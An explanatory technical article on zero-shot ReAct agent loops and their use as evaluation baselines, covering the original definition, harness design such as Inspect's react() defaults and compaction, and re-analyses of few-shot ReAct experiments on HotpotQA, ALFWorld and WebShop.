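# Zero-shot ReAct agent loops and their use as a baseline in agent evaluation

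## How a ReAct loop works and what zero-shot means

A language model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it answers once and cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, and the simplest such software is a loop. A program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. Researchers call this a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting".

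A ReAct loop is zero-shot when its prompt contains instructions and tool descriptions but no examples of solved tasks. Evaluators use zero-shot loops to compare models and as a baseline for more elaborate agents. The resulting scores depend on both the model and the loop, and how much each contributes depends on details that are easy to overlook.

### The formal definition

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop its name and its usual definition. They start from an agent that deals with an environment step by step; the environment might be a text game, a shopping site or a search tool for Wikipedia. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t from a set A of permitted actions. It chooses by a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives each possible action a probability in light of the context c_t. The context is the whole history up to that point:

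c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

For a language-model agent the context is a text, and the task itself arrives with the first observation.

The trouble is that the right action may follow from the context only after a good deal of inference. In one household game, an agent that could only act went on issuing impossible commands, because it had failed to work out from the text that the sink in front of it held no pepper shaker. The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose is a single change to the setting. They enlarge the action set from A to

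Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. An action from L is a thought. The two kinds of action update the context differently:

- after a thought â_t in L: c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)
- after an ordinary action a_t in A: c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

A thought produces no observation because the environment never receives it. It still affects the model's next choice by adding to the context, c_{t+1}, a conclusion that was only implicit before. For example, once the context includes "the sink is empty, so try the cabinet", the next action is easy to choose. Yao and colleagues list several other uses for thoughts, including splitting a goal into parts, extracting the relevant fact from a long observation, and changing the plan after a failure.

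This definition doesn't require the model to think before every action. In the 2022 experiments, the model alternated strictly between thoughts and actions for question answering, but it decided when to write a thought in the household game and on the shopping site, which take many more actions. The fixed cycle of thought, action and observation is therefore one setting of ReAct, though many descriptions present it as the essence of the method. Because L is unlimited, an agent that had to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful would face a hopeless search, so the method was not practical before large language models. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model already trained on a great deal of text, without changing its weights.

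### The loop in code, and one task worked through

Stripped to its control flow, the loop fits in ten lines:

```
context = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
for step in 1 .. max_steps:
    output = model(context)          # a thought, an action, or both
    context = context + output
    if output has no action:
        continue                     # a thought alone: nothing to observe
    if output.action is submit:
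        return output.answer
    context = context + environment(output.action)
return "no answer"
```

Whoever runs the loop has to choose max_steps and decide what to do with a run that reaches it. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and five on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers on HotpotQA and 1.33% of those on FEVER used every step, so the limits probably had little effect on their scores. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) allows twenty steps on HotpotQA and marks a run wrong if it reaches the limit without the closing "Finish" action, even if the agent has already found the answer.

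In this invented task, two files list a club's spending, and the agent must find how much travel spending rose from 2024 to 2025. It has a tool that reads files and a tool that submits an answer. P stands for the opening prompt, and T, A and O stand for thoughts, actions and observations.

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: I need the travel figure from each file. | A1: read_file("budget_2024.txt") | O1: Amounts in euros. Rent 18,000. Travel 4,200. | P, T1, A1, O1 |
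| 2 | T2: Travel was 4,200 euros in 2024. Now the other year. | A2: read_file("budget_2025.txt") | O2: Amounts in thousands of euros. Rent 18.6. Travel 5.1. | P, T1, A1, O1, T2, A2, O2 |
| 3 | T3: This file counts in thousands, so 5.1 means 5,100. The rise is 5,100 − 4,200 = 900. | A3: submit("900 euros") | None: the loop ends. | P, T1, A1, O1, T2, A2, O2, T3, A3 |

The mismatch of units is in the context as soon as O2 arrives, but a model that had to answer immediately, without the thought in turn 3, could easily subtract the wrong numbers.

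As the last column also shows, the program resends the entire context with each call because the model keeps no memory between calls. If the prompt has p tokens (the word fragments that models read) and each turn adds k more, the model reads a total of np + kn(n−1)/2 tokens over n turns. With p = 1,000, k = 500 and a hundred turns, the last call alone contains 50,500 tokens and the whole run about 2.6 million. Long runs can also outgrow the context window, the largest text that a model accepts, so a loop needs a rule for that case.

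### From few-shot to zero-shot

The 2022 agent was few-shot, meaning its prompt contained solved tasks, called exemplars. Yao and colleagues randomly chose six training questions for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and wrote out by hand how to solve each one, including the thoughts. For ALFWorld, a household game, they annotated three solved games for each type of chore and put two of the three in each prompt.

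These exemplars showed the model how to recover from a failed search, as well as what format to follow. In one of them, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" fails and the tool returns a list of similar titles; the solver picks the film from the list and searches again. This example was useful because the tools were deliberately weak. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence that contained a given string, and "finish" ended the task.

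Writing exemplars by hand for every new set of tools is slow, and software libraries soon offered a version of ReAct without them. The best-known early case is "zero-shot-react-description", an agent type in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. According to LangChain's *Agents*, it accepts any number of tools and chooses among them solely by their descriptions, so every tool needs one. LangChain also had a "react-docstore" agent that reproduced the Wikipedia set-up of 2022. It accepted exactly two tools, which had to be named Search and Lookup.

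The full prompt in LangChain's *ZeroShotAgent* lists the tools and then describes an order of lines: question, thought, action, action input and observation. The lines from thought to observation can repeat. The prompt contains no solved question and ends with "Thought:", so the model starts by continuing a thought. IBM's *What is a ReAct agent?* explains that this setup is called "zero-shot" because, with the ready-made prompt, the model needs no further examples to behave as a ReAct agent. In a demonstration in LangChain's *MRKL*, the model is asked for the age of an actor's girlfriend raised to the power 0.43. It searches for her name and then her age, sends 25^0.43 to a calculator and reports 3.99.

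A minimal prompt of this kind for the budget task could read:

```
You can use these tools:
  read_file(path)  - gives you the text of a file
  submit(answer)   - records your answer and ends the task

In a ReAct loop, the model writes a line that starts with "Thought:" and reasons about what to do. It then writes a line that starts with "Action:" and makes one tool call. The result comes back on a line that starts with "Observation:". The model repeats these steps until it can submit.

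Task: budget_2024.txt and budget_2025.txt list a club's spending.
By how much did travel spending rise?
```

With such a prompt, the program has to find the action in free text, and a misspelt tool name or a missing line can make the run fail. Most current agents avoid this through native tool calling, which keeps the same loop but has the model return the tool's name and arguments as structured data. According to IBM, OpenAI introduced the technique as "function calling" in June 2023. *AgentType* now marks LangChain's text-based agent as deprecated and directs users to LangGraph, a newer LangChain library that supports tool calling.

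"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so a model may have trained on thousands of tool-using episodes and still run zero-shot. Such training is probably why exemplars are no longer needed for most purposes, though they can still help. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested a robot-control agent built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with and without one annotated demonstration in its context. On a task that required standing a picture frame against a pen holder, the agent succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes without the demonstration and in 13 of 20 with it. On a task that required fitting a gear between two others, it succeeded in 3 of 20 either way, although with the demonstration it did start carrying the gear to the right place and lowering it. Two tasks are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a zero-shot score can be far below what the same model achieves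 with one example, and that the size of the gap is hard to predict. Researchers also still study few-shot ReAct. For example, *ClusterFewshot* automates the choice of up to four exemplars per prompt.

### Harness and loop design

The ten lines above leave out most of what a working agent needs, including the prompt wording, the tools, error handling and a way to manage the growing context. The harness is all the software around the model, including the loop. Many papers call it the "scaffold" instead, and some use the two words for different things. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the scaffold is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, while the harness is the part that calls the model, executes its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues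 against the split because a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents, and it uses one word for the whole layer. Using one word seems better for reading evaluations, since a score depends on the whole layer.

An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records runs and grades the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from an agent harness, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the agent harness and the model working together.

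Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives the strictest definition. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model ignores its instructions. The bare ReAct loop has the first two, and its step limit arguably supplies the fourth. It lacks the third because it only accumulates history, which Macedo classes as a "naive wrapper". The textbook loop therefore falls just short of being a harness, and any usable version adds something to it.

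Loop design refers more narrowly to the control flow inside the harness. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five basic patterns: ReAct, generating code and repairing it after tests, planning before executing, retrying the whole task, and searching a tree of alternatives. Eleven of the agents combined several patterns. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compared Ark, a small research prototype, with two far larger programs, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenCode. All three run a ReAct loop, written as an ordinary "while" loop, in which the model picks the next tool. Calling a system "a ReAct agent" therefore describes its control flow but very little else about its harness.

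### A present-day implementation: Inspect's react()

Inspect is the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its react() function is a zero-shot ReAct loop with native tool calling, and UK AISI's guide *ReAct Agent* recommends it as the baseline for more complex agents. The function has a setting for nearly every decision that the pseudocode leaves out. The defaults below come from that guide and from the function's reference entry, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*.

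| Decision | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| How to ask for reasoning | One sentence in the system prompt | Any other prompt, or none |
| What ends a run | A call to the submit() tool | The first reply without a tool call |
| Reply without a tool call | A message that urges the model on | Another message, or a function that may end the run |
| Number of submissions | One | Several, with a chance to continue after a wrong answer |
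| Refusal by a content filter | No retry | A fixed number of retries |
| Context nearly full | No action | Compaction |
| Context overflows | The run ends | Truncation |

The default prompt tells the model that it has tools and will see their results. It also instructs the model to "do some reasoning before your actions" and to explain how the calls fit its plan. The loop executes a tool call even if the model returns it with no accompanying text, so a run of react() may contain no written thoughts.

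The submit() tool exists because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. If the loop stops at the first reply without a tool call, this mistake ends the run, and the grader scores the unfinished work. With submit(), the harness can distinguish a missed call from a finished task. After a missed call, it sends a standard message telling the model to go on to the next step using its own judgement, or to call submit() if it believes it is done. Turning submit() off makes the loop stop at the first reply without a tool call again. The same model could well score differently on the same tasks under the two rules, and the difference would mostly affect models that tend to announce calls without making them. The tool also allows evaluators to grant several attempts, which changes what the score means.

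By default, react() stops the run when the context window overflows. With automatic truncation turned on, it instead cuts the conversation by roughly 30% and continues. UK AISI warns that a cap on the number of messages may then never take effect, because truncation keeps removing messages.

Compaction acts earlier, by default once the text fills 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods. One has a model summarise the history and replaces the conversation with the summary. Another trims the conversation to roughly its most recent 80%. A third deletes the model's internal reasoning from all but the latest turn, then the results of all but the three latest tool calls. If the third method had run on a longer version of the budget task, it would have deleted the contents of the 2024 file after three further tool calls. The figure 4,200 would have survived only if the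 model had repeated it in ordinary text, outside its internal reasoning.

When the harness changes the history before passing it to the model, the model chooses its next action by π(a_t | f(c_t)) instead of the 2022 ReAct paper's π(a_t | c_t), where f is the change the harness makes. The evaluation log still holds all of c_t, so its readers see text that was no longer in the model's input.

UK AISI itself counts urging the model on and handling overflow as enhancements to a basic tool loop, so react() is already a little more than minimal. It also changes from one release to the next. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records four relevant repairs in October 2026 alone:

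- Overflow recovery had dropped the task from the recorded conversation that graders see.
- Compaction had started too early on OpenAI's reasoning models, because it counted replayed reasoning twice.
- A second overflow right after a forced compaction could make the loop resend the same request indefinitely.
- Automatic compaction had duplicated the task prompt when it used the model provider's own compaction service.

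Each of these could change results on long tasks, and the second affected only one company's models. Two evaluators who both report using "Inspect's ReAct agent" with compaction switched on may have run different harnesses if their version numbers differ.

Inspect also includes deepagent(), which builds on react() and adds sub-agents, a memory and a planning tool. Its defaults also differ from those of react(), with compaction turned on and three retries after refusals. Anyone comparing the two functions with their default settings would attribute any effect of compaction or retries to planning and delegation.

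### Other meanings of "zero-shot"

Authors also use "zero-shot" for things other than a loop without exemplars. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) use it for a model that writes one thought and takes one action, with no loop. In their puzzles, the model must place a ball in a simulated physical scene so that a chain of collisions produces a given result. On the two hardest levels, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved 0% "zero-shot", but 11% and 20% with a ReAct loop of up to 25 turns in which it could try out placements. The ReAct scores, not the 0%, are the ones that match a ReAct loop without exemplars. Chandra and colleagues also write of skills that transfer "zero-shot" to harder puzzles, meaning that the agent had no earlier runs on those puzzles to learn from.

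In robotics, "zero-shot" can describe the whole test protocol. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) sets three conditions for a zero-shot result: no preparation on the target task, no demonstrations, and a single execution of each case without a reset. During that execution the agent loops freely, inspecting the scene, rewriting its programs and picking up objects it has dropped. These conditions are stricter than the usual sense of zero-shot because they forbid reruns as well as examples. They are looser in one respect, because they exclude only preparation for a particular task. StellarEdge AI improved the harness's shared tools over 13 rounds while tracking scores on the same benchmark.

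The term "ReAct" is ambiguous too. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses it for a loop with demonstrations in the prompt and an explicit instruction to write a thought with each action. The paper calls the plain tool-calling loop, which has neither, the "zero-shot Default". Its score for a zero-shot ReAct loop in the sense of Inspect's react() is therefore in the "Default" row.

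## Experiments on the original prompts: does interleaving thoughts and actions help?

The original evidence for the ReAct loop comes from few-shot experiments. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on two question sets, a household game, and a shopping site. On all four, an agent that wrote thoughts between its actions did better than one that only acted, by a small margin on the question sets and a large one on the game and the shopping site. Later experiments with the same prompts suggest that much of the agent's success came from the prompts' examples, which a zero-shot loop lacks.

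### Question answering and fact checking

Yao and colleagues built the competing prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct exemplars, so every method saw the same solved questions.

- Standard prompting keeps only each question and its answer.
- Chain of thought also keeps the reasoning but has no actions or observations, so the model must rely on its memory for facts.
- Self-consistency samples 21 chains of thought and returns the most common answer.
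- Act-only prompting keeps the actions and observations and drops the thoughts.

They also tried two combinations of ReAct and self-consistency. One starts with ReAct and falls back on self-consistency if the agent runs out of steps. The other starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if fewer than half of the samples agree. Exact match, the measure used on HotpotQA, counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches the reference answer.

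| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone scored two points below chain of thought, and even below standard prompting, in which the model neither reasons in writing nor searches. On FEVER, it scored 4.6 points above chain of thought. Yao and colleagues suggest that looking facts up helps more on FEVER because the true and false versions of a claim may differ in only one small detail.

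ReAct's thoughts added only 1.7 points over act-only prompting on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. The fallback rule of answering from memory after a failed search added 7.7 points to ReAct's HotpotQA score. Even the combinations scored far below the best systems with task-specific training, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

### How the runs failed

To compare ReAct and chain of thought more closely on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues randomly sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method and labelled all 200 by hand.

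| Answer | Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect | Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Incorrect | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Right answer, but wording differs from the reference | 29% | 28% |

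Hallucination caused more than half of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct, which could look facts up. Both methods got roughly seven questions in ten wrong, but ReAct made more reasoning errors. These caused failures in about 34% of all ReAct runs and about 11% of chain-of-thought runs. Yao and colleagues blame the rigid sequence of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less freedom to build an argument. Some of ReAct's other failures came from failed searches, partly because the search tool was deliberately weak. A better tool might have put ReAct ahead of chain of thought instead of two points behind.

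The last row of the table suggests that exact match rejected an answer that was right in substance on about a fifth of all questions. This lowers both scores by a similar amount, so it does not affect their order. Among correct answers, about three of the 50 runs in one sample contained hallucination, against seven of 50 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the failures, the differences in hallucination and reasoning errors are too large to be easily explained by chance.

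One reasoning error was specific to ReAct. The model would repeat an earlier thought and action, receive the same observation, and continue this way until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. Each repetition may also make another more likely, because it adds a further copy of the pattern to the context. This failure does not depend on exemplars, so a zero-shot loop can have the same problem.

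### Household chores and shopping

Thoughts made a larger difference in the household game ALFWorld and on the shopping site WebShop, which both take many more actions than a Wikipedia search. ALFWorld has six types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. For each type, Yao and colleagues made six prompts, one for every ordered pair of their three annotated games, and ran all six on the same 134 unseen games. The act-only prompts used the same pairs without the thoughts. On WebShop, which offers 1.18 million real products, the agent was given one example and tested on 500 shopping instructions. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement.

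| Agent | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 45 (best of six prompts) | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 71 (best of six), 57 (average) | 40.0 |
| ReAct with restricted thoughts | 53 (best of six), 48 (average) | – |
| Imitation learning | 37 (best of eight runs) | 29.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | – | 28.7 |
| Human experts | – | 59.6 |

On ALFWorld, even the worst ReAct prompt, with a 48% success rate, beat the best act-only prompt. Across six pairs of prompts, adding thoughts produced a relative increase in success rate of 33% to 90%, with an average of 62%. The average act-only success rate was therefore probably about 35%. Without thoughts, the agent often split the goal into the wrong parts or lost track of where things were.

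The row for restricted thoughts tests whether any kind of thought would work as well. The exemplars in this version contained only thoughts that broke down the current goal or named the current subgoal, leaving out thoughts about whether a subgoal was complete, what should come next and where an object was likely to be. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, so PaLM-540B's performance depended on what the thoughts contained.

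The choice of exemplars also mattered. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% depending only on which two of three solved games were in the prompt and in what order. The scores by chore also suggest this. The act-only scores are 88%, 42%, 74%, 67%, 72% and 41%, with a mean of 64%, so they can hardly come from the single trial that scored 45% overall. Each is probably the best of six trials for that chore alone. ReAct's mean, calculated the same way, is 75%, so its lead over act-only shrinks from 26 points to 11. Some of this is luck, because there are only about 22 games per chore and the best of six trials overstates an agent's ability. Still, picking good exemplars for each chore seems to have helped the act-only agent about as much as thoughts did.

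Yao and colleagues also ran the best ReAct prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 78.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 70.9% for PaLM. This shows that the method worked on a second model, but without an act-only run on GPT-3, it is unclear how much the thoughts contributed to the score.

### Rearranging the exemplars

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reused the published ALFWorld prompts and code, changing only the exemplars. Each prompt normally contained two solved games with the same chore as the game to be played. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 games and, to save money, ran GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60, ten for each chore.

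Their main variation gathered all the thoughts of an exemplar into one long thought at the start. This required some rewriting, since the agent has not yet seen where anything is at that point. For example, "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it" became a plan for what to do once the agent finds the bottle. Another version also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location".

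| Change to the exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct prompt) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts at the front, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Steps within each thought reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
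| Two failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Two failed actions, with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, useless repetitions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Six exemplars, one for each chore | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of two from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
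| Both from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the scores of all three OpenAI models by 17 to 20 points. Chance would rarely produce gains of that size, even for GPT-4, which went from 14 to 26 wins in 60 games. Claude Opus fell from 34 wins to 30, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Verma and colleagues conclude that interleaving is not what makes ReAct work. That seems right for these models and this game, but the experiment doesn't show whether thoughts help at all, because the rearranged prompt still has the model write a plan before it acts. An agent that thinks only once, at the start, is arguably still a ReAct agent under the 2022 definition, which lets the model decide when to think.

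The placebo prompt replaced every thought in the exemplars with a stock phrase telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. If the content of thoughts mattered, scores should have fallen sharply. The three OpenAI models' scores changed by amounts that chance could explain, but Claude Opus fell from 34 wins to 18. Verma and colleagues report this decline but still treat the experiment as refuting the idea that task-specific reasoning drives performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the model with the best original score lost nearly half of its wins.

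### Copying from the exemplars

Taking both exemplars from a different chore had the largest effect. No model then won more than 6.6% of its games, although the chores share up to 80% of their actions. Verma and colleagues infer that the models were retrieving a solution from the prompt and adapting it, and that ReAct's performance actually comes from the similarity between exemplar and task.

A simpler explanation for part of the collapse is that the substitute exemplars solved tasks that didn't require the new task's main command. The prompt had no list of permitted commands, so the model had to learn them from the exemplars. The exemplars for heating tasks showed an agent putting down one object, and those for cooling tasks showed it putting down two. The exemplars for cleaning tasks showed it cooling something, and those for examining an object under a lamp showed it cleaning something.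 The game accepts only exact phrasing, such as "put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1", so even a competent player who had never seen the right phrase could fail. The result for six exemplars fits either explanation, because a prompt with one solved game of every chore contains both a solution to copy and all the commands.

Two smaller tests avoid this problem. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when its exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task required putting down two. The rate fell from 18% to 0% when the exemplars showed how to heat an object and then put it in its place, and the task only required putting an object somewhere. The exemplars contained every command the new task needed, but the model usually failed to adapt them. This is good evidence of copying, though it covers only one model.

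Garbled exemplars make the synonym test much weaker than it looks. Verma and colleagues changed names such as "cabinet" to "cupboard" in the exemplars but not in the game, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the published version of the study, includes the altered exemplar. Replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" also changed the command "open", so the agent in the exemplar "oballpointpens" the refrigerator and finds a "saucepanato" instead of a potato. A model that followed this example would issue commands that the game does not recognise. The drop may show that GPT-3.5-Turbo copied its exemplars, but not that ordinary synonyms confused it. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus lost little or nothing, even with the garbled text.

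The similarity of exemplars also explains less about the 2022 results than the two papers suggest. Yao and colleagues gave the act-only and ReAct agents exemplars from the same chores, so both could copy a similar solution. Copying could explain much of either agent's score, but not the gap between them, unless the thoughts made the exemplars easier to copy.

### The act-only control and the output format

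The preprint had no act-only control, so it could not show what the agents would do without thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues add this control and also test a later release of GPT-4.

| Model | Games | Act-only (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 (later release) | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 |

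The ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct is six points higher here than the 44.7% in the preprint. Two models did better with thoughts and two without, but three of the four differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is the later GPT-4, which won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them.

The variation with failed actions supports this result. Its printed exemplar contains no thoughts, so it is in effect an act-only prompt with two mistakes added. The later GPT-4 scored 60% with this prompt, but 36.6% when the exemplar included thoughts explaining the mistakes. GPT-4 could evidently play the game, and did much worse when the prompt led it to write thoughts.

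It is less clear what went wrong, but the thoughts themselves may have been bad. Bhambri and colleagues print the thoughts from a run in which the agent must put a pencil on a shelf. It finds the pencil, then reasons that the shelf is empty and so it needs to find another shelf. At the next shelf it objects that there is already a mug on it, and it never recovers. The agent solved the same task when all the thoughts came at the start.

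The other possibility is that the program could not parse the model's output. Every Claude model scored 0% with the original prompt. Bhambri and colleagues then added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra text, which helped Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus but not Claude Haiku, a smaller model. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, scored zero with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands and the program could not separate the two. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a better parser, to keep conditions the same for all models. That rule is defensible for comparing prompts, but it means that GPT-4o's zero does not show how well it reasons. Native tool calling removes most of this parsing problem.

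The new results on WebShop are even harder to interpret. Every model scored 9% or less with every prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM-540B in 2022. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping instructions resembled the exemplar less than the original ones did. A fault in how the newer models worked with the old program would also produce scores like these. GPT-4 scored 4% with ReAct and 8% with act-only, a difference of two purchases out of fifty, and comparisons between prompts mean little when scores are this low.

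The published 95% confidence intervals match a sample of 100 for every model, although the actual samples on ALFWorld were 134 and 60 games. For GPT-4 with all thoughts at the front, the published interval is about 10 points either side of 43.3%, but with 60 games it should be more than 12.

### A partial replication

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, ran a similar comparison on the same 134 games, with one exemplar per prompt. They compared ReAct with an agent that wrote no thoughts and with one that planned at the first step and then only acted. They were mainly testing their own method, ReflAct, which has the model describe its current state in relation to the goal before every action.

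| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) | One plan at the start (%) | ReflAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both scored zero in the study by Bhambri and colleagues. In these experiments they reached 85.1% and 29.1% with ReAct, so the earlier study's set-up caused the zeros.

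Thoughts helped all four models, which contradicts the claim that ReAct's thoughts contribute little. Only the gain for Llama 3.1 70B is clearly beyond chance when taken alone, but all four models improved, and success rates on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, were also higher with thoughts. The results do support Verma and colleagues' finding that a single plan at the start works as well on ALFWorld as a thought before every action. On ScienceWorld, however, a single plan was not enough for Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded in 27.5% of tasks with ReAct, 14.7% with one plan at the start and 14.2% without thoughts. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to remember and follow an early plan. An initial plan is also less useful when the agent cannot foresee what it will find.

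To see how thoughts affect actions, they measured the entropy of the model's choice at each step:

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

Here π(a | c) is the probability of action a in context c, and the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing among about 3.4 and 1.35 equally likely actions, respectively.

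A thought makes the model favor some actions more strongly, whether or not the thought is right. Kim and colleagues showed this by pausing a game in which the agent had to heat an apple and inserting different thoughts at the same point. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and a mistaken one made unsuitable actions more likely. Yao and colleagues had described a similar case in 2022, in which a person turned a failing game into a success by deleting an invented sentence from one thought and adding hints to another.

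This mechanism can explain why thoughts help in some runs and hurt in others. With thoughts, even GPT-4o failed some games that it won without them. In one failure that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent was looking for a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet again. It ended up in a loop much like the one Yao and colleagues found on HotpotQA.

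The ReflAct results suggest that the kind of thought can matter more than having thoughts at all. With Llama 3.1 8B, ReAct scored 7.5 points higher than acting without thoughts, and ReflAct scored 31.4 points higher than ReAct. Thoughts that only stated the situation or the goal did no better than ReAct. However, the comparison comes from ReflAct's inventors, who changed both the instruction and the exemplar, so the larger gain reflects the combined effect of both changes.

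### What carries over to zero-shot loops

All of these experiments used exemplars, and most of the models are several generations old. A zero-shot prompt has no solved task to copy, so similarity between exemplar and task cannot raise its score. However, ALFWorld has been public since 2020, so a recent model's training data may well include its games or transcripts of other agents playing them, which could reveal the answers.

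The 2022 exemplars showed the model which commands existed, how to lay out its thoughts and actions, and how to search. A zero-shot prompt has to describe the commands and the layout instead. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes such a prompt for ALFWorld. It tells the model to write one line of thought and then one line of action, and it adds a list of the available actions to every observation. The agent therefore does not have to guess how to phrase a command, which removes one likely cause of the collapse with mismatched exemplars.

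The model itself has to supply the strategy for a search. In an early result, Yao and colleagues found that training could teach small models to combine reasoning with search when a handful of exemplars in the prompt had not. They prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, and ReAct was the worst of four methods. After they trained both models on 3,000 runs in which a ReAct agent had found the right answer, ReAct became the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with any prompt.

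The 26-point gain on ALFWorld in 2022 and GPT-4's 43-point loss are not sound estimates of how written thoughts affect a zero-shot agent today. In every act-only control, the exemplars showed an agent acting without thoughts, and Bhambri and colleagues observed that models then wrote none. A zero-shot prompt has no such exemplars, and a model trained to reason may do so before each action even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

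Running ReAct zero-shot spares an evaluator the arbitrary choice of exemplars. PaLM-540B's score on ALFWorld could vary by 23 points with the selection and order of two exemplars, and the best pair for one model may not be the best for another. The evaluator still has to word the instructions, and the wording can matter just as much. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, the added instruction that made Claude Opus usable eliminated nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's wins.

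## Tests of written thoughts against built-in tool calling

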